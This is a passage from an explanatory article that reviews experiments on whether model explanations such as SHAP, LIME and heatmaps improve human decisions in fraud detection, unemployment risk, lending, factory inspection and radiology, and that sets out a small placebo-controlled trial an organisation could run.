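The experiment was too small to rule out an effect of the explanations on fraud detection. Each condition had only about 75 fraudulent payments, so even the fall from 49% to 38% in the share caught could be due to chance, and a real benefit of similar size could have gone undetected.

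The order of the conditions is a more serious weakness. All three analysts worked first with the data, then with the score, and then with the explanations, starting with SHAP and ending with the placebos. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts got better at ignoring explanations as the experiment went on, which could be why they were slower with SHAP than with random features. Practice or boredom could also have affected the comparison between the score and the explanations.

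### More confidence, but not better decisions

The fraud analysts felt more certain when they had explanations. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP and 36% with LIME. They also lost the most revenue with LIME, yet an organisation that only asked its analysts whether they liked the explanations would have chosen it. The analysts were less confident with the placebos, so they could tell that something was wrong, but they didn't refer more payments to a senior colleague.

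A field experiment at a European public employment agency suggests where some of this confidence comes from. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, studied counsellors who assessed people's risk of long-term unemployment. A tree-based model rated each person's risk as low, medium or high, and the counsellor could accept or change the rating. At three job centres the counsellors also saw the six features with the largest SHAP values, and at three others they saw only the rating.

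The researchers inferred from the counsellors' decisions which features mattered most to them, such as a person's age or whether they received a social integration subsidy. They then compared cases in which at least four of these features were among the model's top six with cases in which none were. Seeing SHAP raised the counsellors' confidence by 0.28 points more on a five-point scale in the first group of cases. An explanation that matched what they already believed made them more confident in their assessments, which may have been wrong. The published results don't show whether SHAP improved the assessments.

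The evidence is also weaker than the p-values of a few thousandths in Wan and colleagues' tables suggest, because they assigned whole job centres to the two groups. There are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six, so a test based on that assignment could never give a p-value below 0.05. They argue that differences between the centres are unlikely to explain the result, because the effect grew when they compared cases with a larger gap in the number of matching features.

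In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) compared more formats in an online experiment with 288 lay people. Each participant decided on eight loan applications. Some had no help, some saw a random forest's output, and others saw the output with similar applicants, a SHAP chart, an anchor rule or counterfactuals. SHAP and counterfactuals came closest to a significant improvement in accuracy, with p-values of 0.035 and 0.015, but neither met the threshold of 0.01 that the researchers had set because they were testing several hypotheses. The comparison also seems to be with people who had no help, so even a significant improvement might have come from the model's output rather than the explanation.

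An exploratory analysis suggests that counterfactuals could reduce overreliance. Its coefficients imply that they more than doubled the odds of a correct decision when the model was wrong and barely changed them when it was right. This would give operators the help they need, but the model was wrong on only three of the eight loans, so the result could depend on those particular applicants. People also found the counterfactuals harder to understand than the SHAP charts.

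The model's stated confidence affected people's decisions much more clearly than any explanation did. People followed the model far more often when its confidence was high, even though the researchers had chosen the loans so that it was right on only two of the four high-confidence loans and three of the four low-confidence ones. An operator who sees a poorly calibrated probability next to a careful explanation may rely on the probability.

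A larger body of evidence supports the same conclusion. Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which combined 370 results on people making decisions with AI. About half of these results involved explanations, which did not significantly improve decisions on average. Explanations could still work well for some tasks.

### Factory workers and radiologists

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, found such a task. They ran an experiment with 48 workers at a Siemens electronics factory, the entire available workforce of one shift. Each worker had 35 minutes to inspect 200 images of products for missing, wrong or faulty components. Everyone saw a picture of a faultless product for comparison and an AI quality score from 0 to 100. One randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap marking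 where the AI suspected a defect.

A second experiment followed the same plan with 113 American radiologists, who each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Both experiments used image classifiers, not SVMs.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
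| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on faultless products and accuracy on defective ones, so approving everything scores 50%. The AI alone scored 95.6% on the factory task, and almost three quarters of the workers with heatmaps scored higher. With heatmaps, workers found more defects, and the share of faultless products they rejected fell from about 5% to less than 1%. They took about five seconds per image with or without the heatmap.

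This is the strongest result for explanations in any of these experiments, because the study tested real workers on their normal task and included a comparison group that saw only the score. It had no placebo, such as a random heatmap, which might also have made workers look more carefully but could hardly have shown them where to look. Greater trust in the AI cannot explain the improvement either, because the workers also overruled more of its mistakes.

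The radiologists' results are less reassuring. Their balanced accuracy rose by 4.7 percentage points, and the heatmap group also did slightly better than the AI alone (82.2%), but the radiologists found no more lesions than before. The whole improvement came from clear X-rays, where the false alarm rate fell from about 32% to 23%.

The heatmaps also made the radiologists more likely to accept the AI's mistakes. The rate at which they followed the AI rose by 9.7 percentage points when it was right and by 6.9 points when it was wrong. If all errors are equally harmful, the heatmaps do more good than harm as long as the AI is right in at least 42% of cases. If accepting one of the AI's mistakes is much worse than wrongly overruling it, the heatmaps could do more harm than good even with an accurate AI.

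### Whether the operator can check the answer

One proposal is that explanations help only in tasks where people can use them to verify the model's answer. Guo and colleagues attribute this view to Fok and Weld, and dispute it. The Siemens experiment fits the proposal well. A heatmap that marks a missing component shows the worker where to look, and the worker can quickly check that spot against the reference picture.

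Attributions in a table rarely allow this. A fraud analyst can confirm that a card's billing address is far from the delivery address, but many genuine customers send presents, so the analyst learns that the model used correct data and still doesn't know whether the payment is fraudulent. An operator who reads 6.5 bar on the pressure gauge is in the same position. They could check the alarm itself if the explanation directed them to a valve they could open and inspect for a blockage.

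The radiologists' results show that marking a visible region isn't always enough. They could look at the marked region as easily as the factory workers could, but they had no equivalent of a picture of a faultless product to settle whether a shadow was a lesion. When people can't resolve a doubt by looking, the mark may simply add weight to the AI's answer.

Other results count against the proposal as a general rule. The shaded words in hotel reviews raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, even though nobody can check from a review whether the word "my" means that the writer invented it. Guo and colleagues argue that information can be useful without revealing the right answer, for example by helping people recognize when a model is unreliable. If the exploratory result on counterfactuals is confirmed, it is another exception, because a loan officer can't verify what would have happened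 to a changed application.

The proposal works better as an account of overreliance. A persuasive explanation can help people make more correct decisions just by getting them to follow a good model more often. To catch more of the model's errors, people need some evidence of their own, which the Siemens workers had. But the factory task also differed from fraud detection in that it used images instead of tables and the AI's mistakes were easy to spot. Workers overruled 86% of those mistakes even without a heatmap.

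None of these experiments kept the task and model the same while varying only whether people could check the answer, so the proposal remains a plausible guess. Still, naming a part that the operator can inspect, whenever the SVM's inputs make that possible, is a sensible starting point for an engineer.

### A small trial

An organisation with a dozen operators can run its own test. Using past cases means that nobody stops a real machine or blocks a real payment because of a placebo explanation. The following design takes a few hours of each operator's time.

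1. Collect cases whose true outcome is known and which the SVM did not see in training. Keep the usual shares of faults and of SVM errors.
2. Let the operators decide some of these cases without the SVM, and others with its class and score. If they are already right nearly every time, an explanation can't add much and there is no need to go on.
3. Prepare three versions of each remaining case. The first has the class and score, the second adds the explanation, and the third adds a placebo in the same layout.
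4. Give every operator all three versions, in separate blocks and with different cases in each. There are six possible orders, so two of the twelve operators can take each one.
5. Use the normal screen, with the normal options, including referral to a colleague. Record every decision and how long it took.
6. Calculate how often each operator followed the SVM when it was right and overruled it when it was wrong, separately for the three versions.

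A placebo bar chart can show the attributions from a different case of the same class. A placebo text that quotes readings should give the correct readings of randomly chosen sensors, because operators would notice if readings from another case didn't match the gauges. Operators should learn afterwards which explanations were placebos, so that they don't keep distrusting the real ones.

The size of the trial depends on how often the SVM is wrong. The trial needs about 90 decisions on SVM errors in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the share of errors that operators overrule. If the SVM is wrong in 10% of cases, that means 900 decisions per version, or 75 for each of the twelve operators. Each operator decides 225 cases across the three versions. At 50 seconds per case, this takes about three hours, which can be spread over several shifts. At the five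 seconds that the Siemens workers needed, it takes less than 20 minutes.

This is a minimum, because decisions by the same person tend to be alike. If all twelve operators received the same 225 cases, the results on overreliance would depend on only about 22 SVM errors, so it is better to give them different cases where possible. Adding errors would shorten the trial, but operators might notice that the SVM had become unreliable and start to ignore it. The two fraud experiments show how much such choices can matter, although they differed in more than their share of fraud.

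The engineer can subtract each operator's result with the score alone from their result with the explanation, then check whether the twelve differences are consistently above zero. Comparing the explanation with the placebo in the same way shows whether the explanation's content matters. The engineer should also add up the cost of wrong decisions and of the time spent in each version, using costs the organisation agreed on before the trial.

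The organisation should also decide in advance what it will do with each result. If the explanation reduces total costs compared with both the score alone and the placebo, operators should get it. If it does no better than the placebo, it should not be given to them. If operators follow the SVM more often both when it is right and when it is wrong, the explanation only makes the SVM more persuasive. A plain statement of the SVM's error rate might do the same in less time, as it did for the hotel reviews.

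If the organisation introduces the explanation, it should repeat the comparison with the score alone after a few months. By then the operators may have learned to use the explanation better, or stopped reading it.
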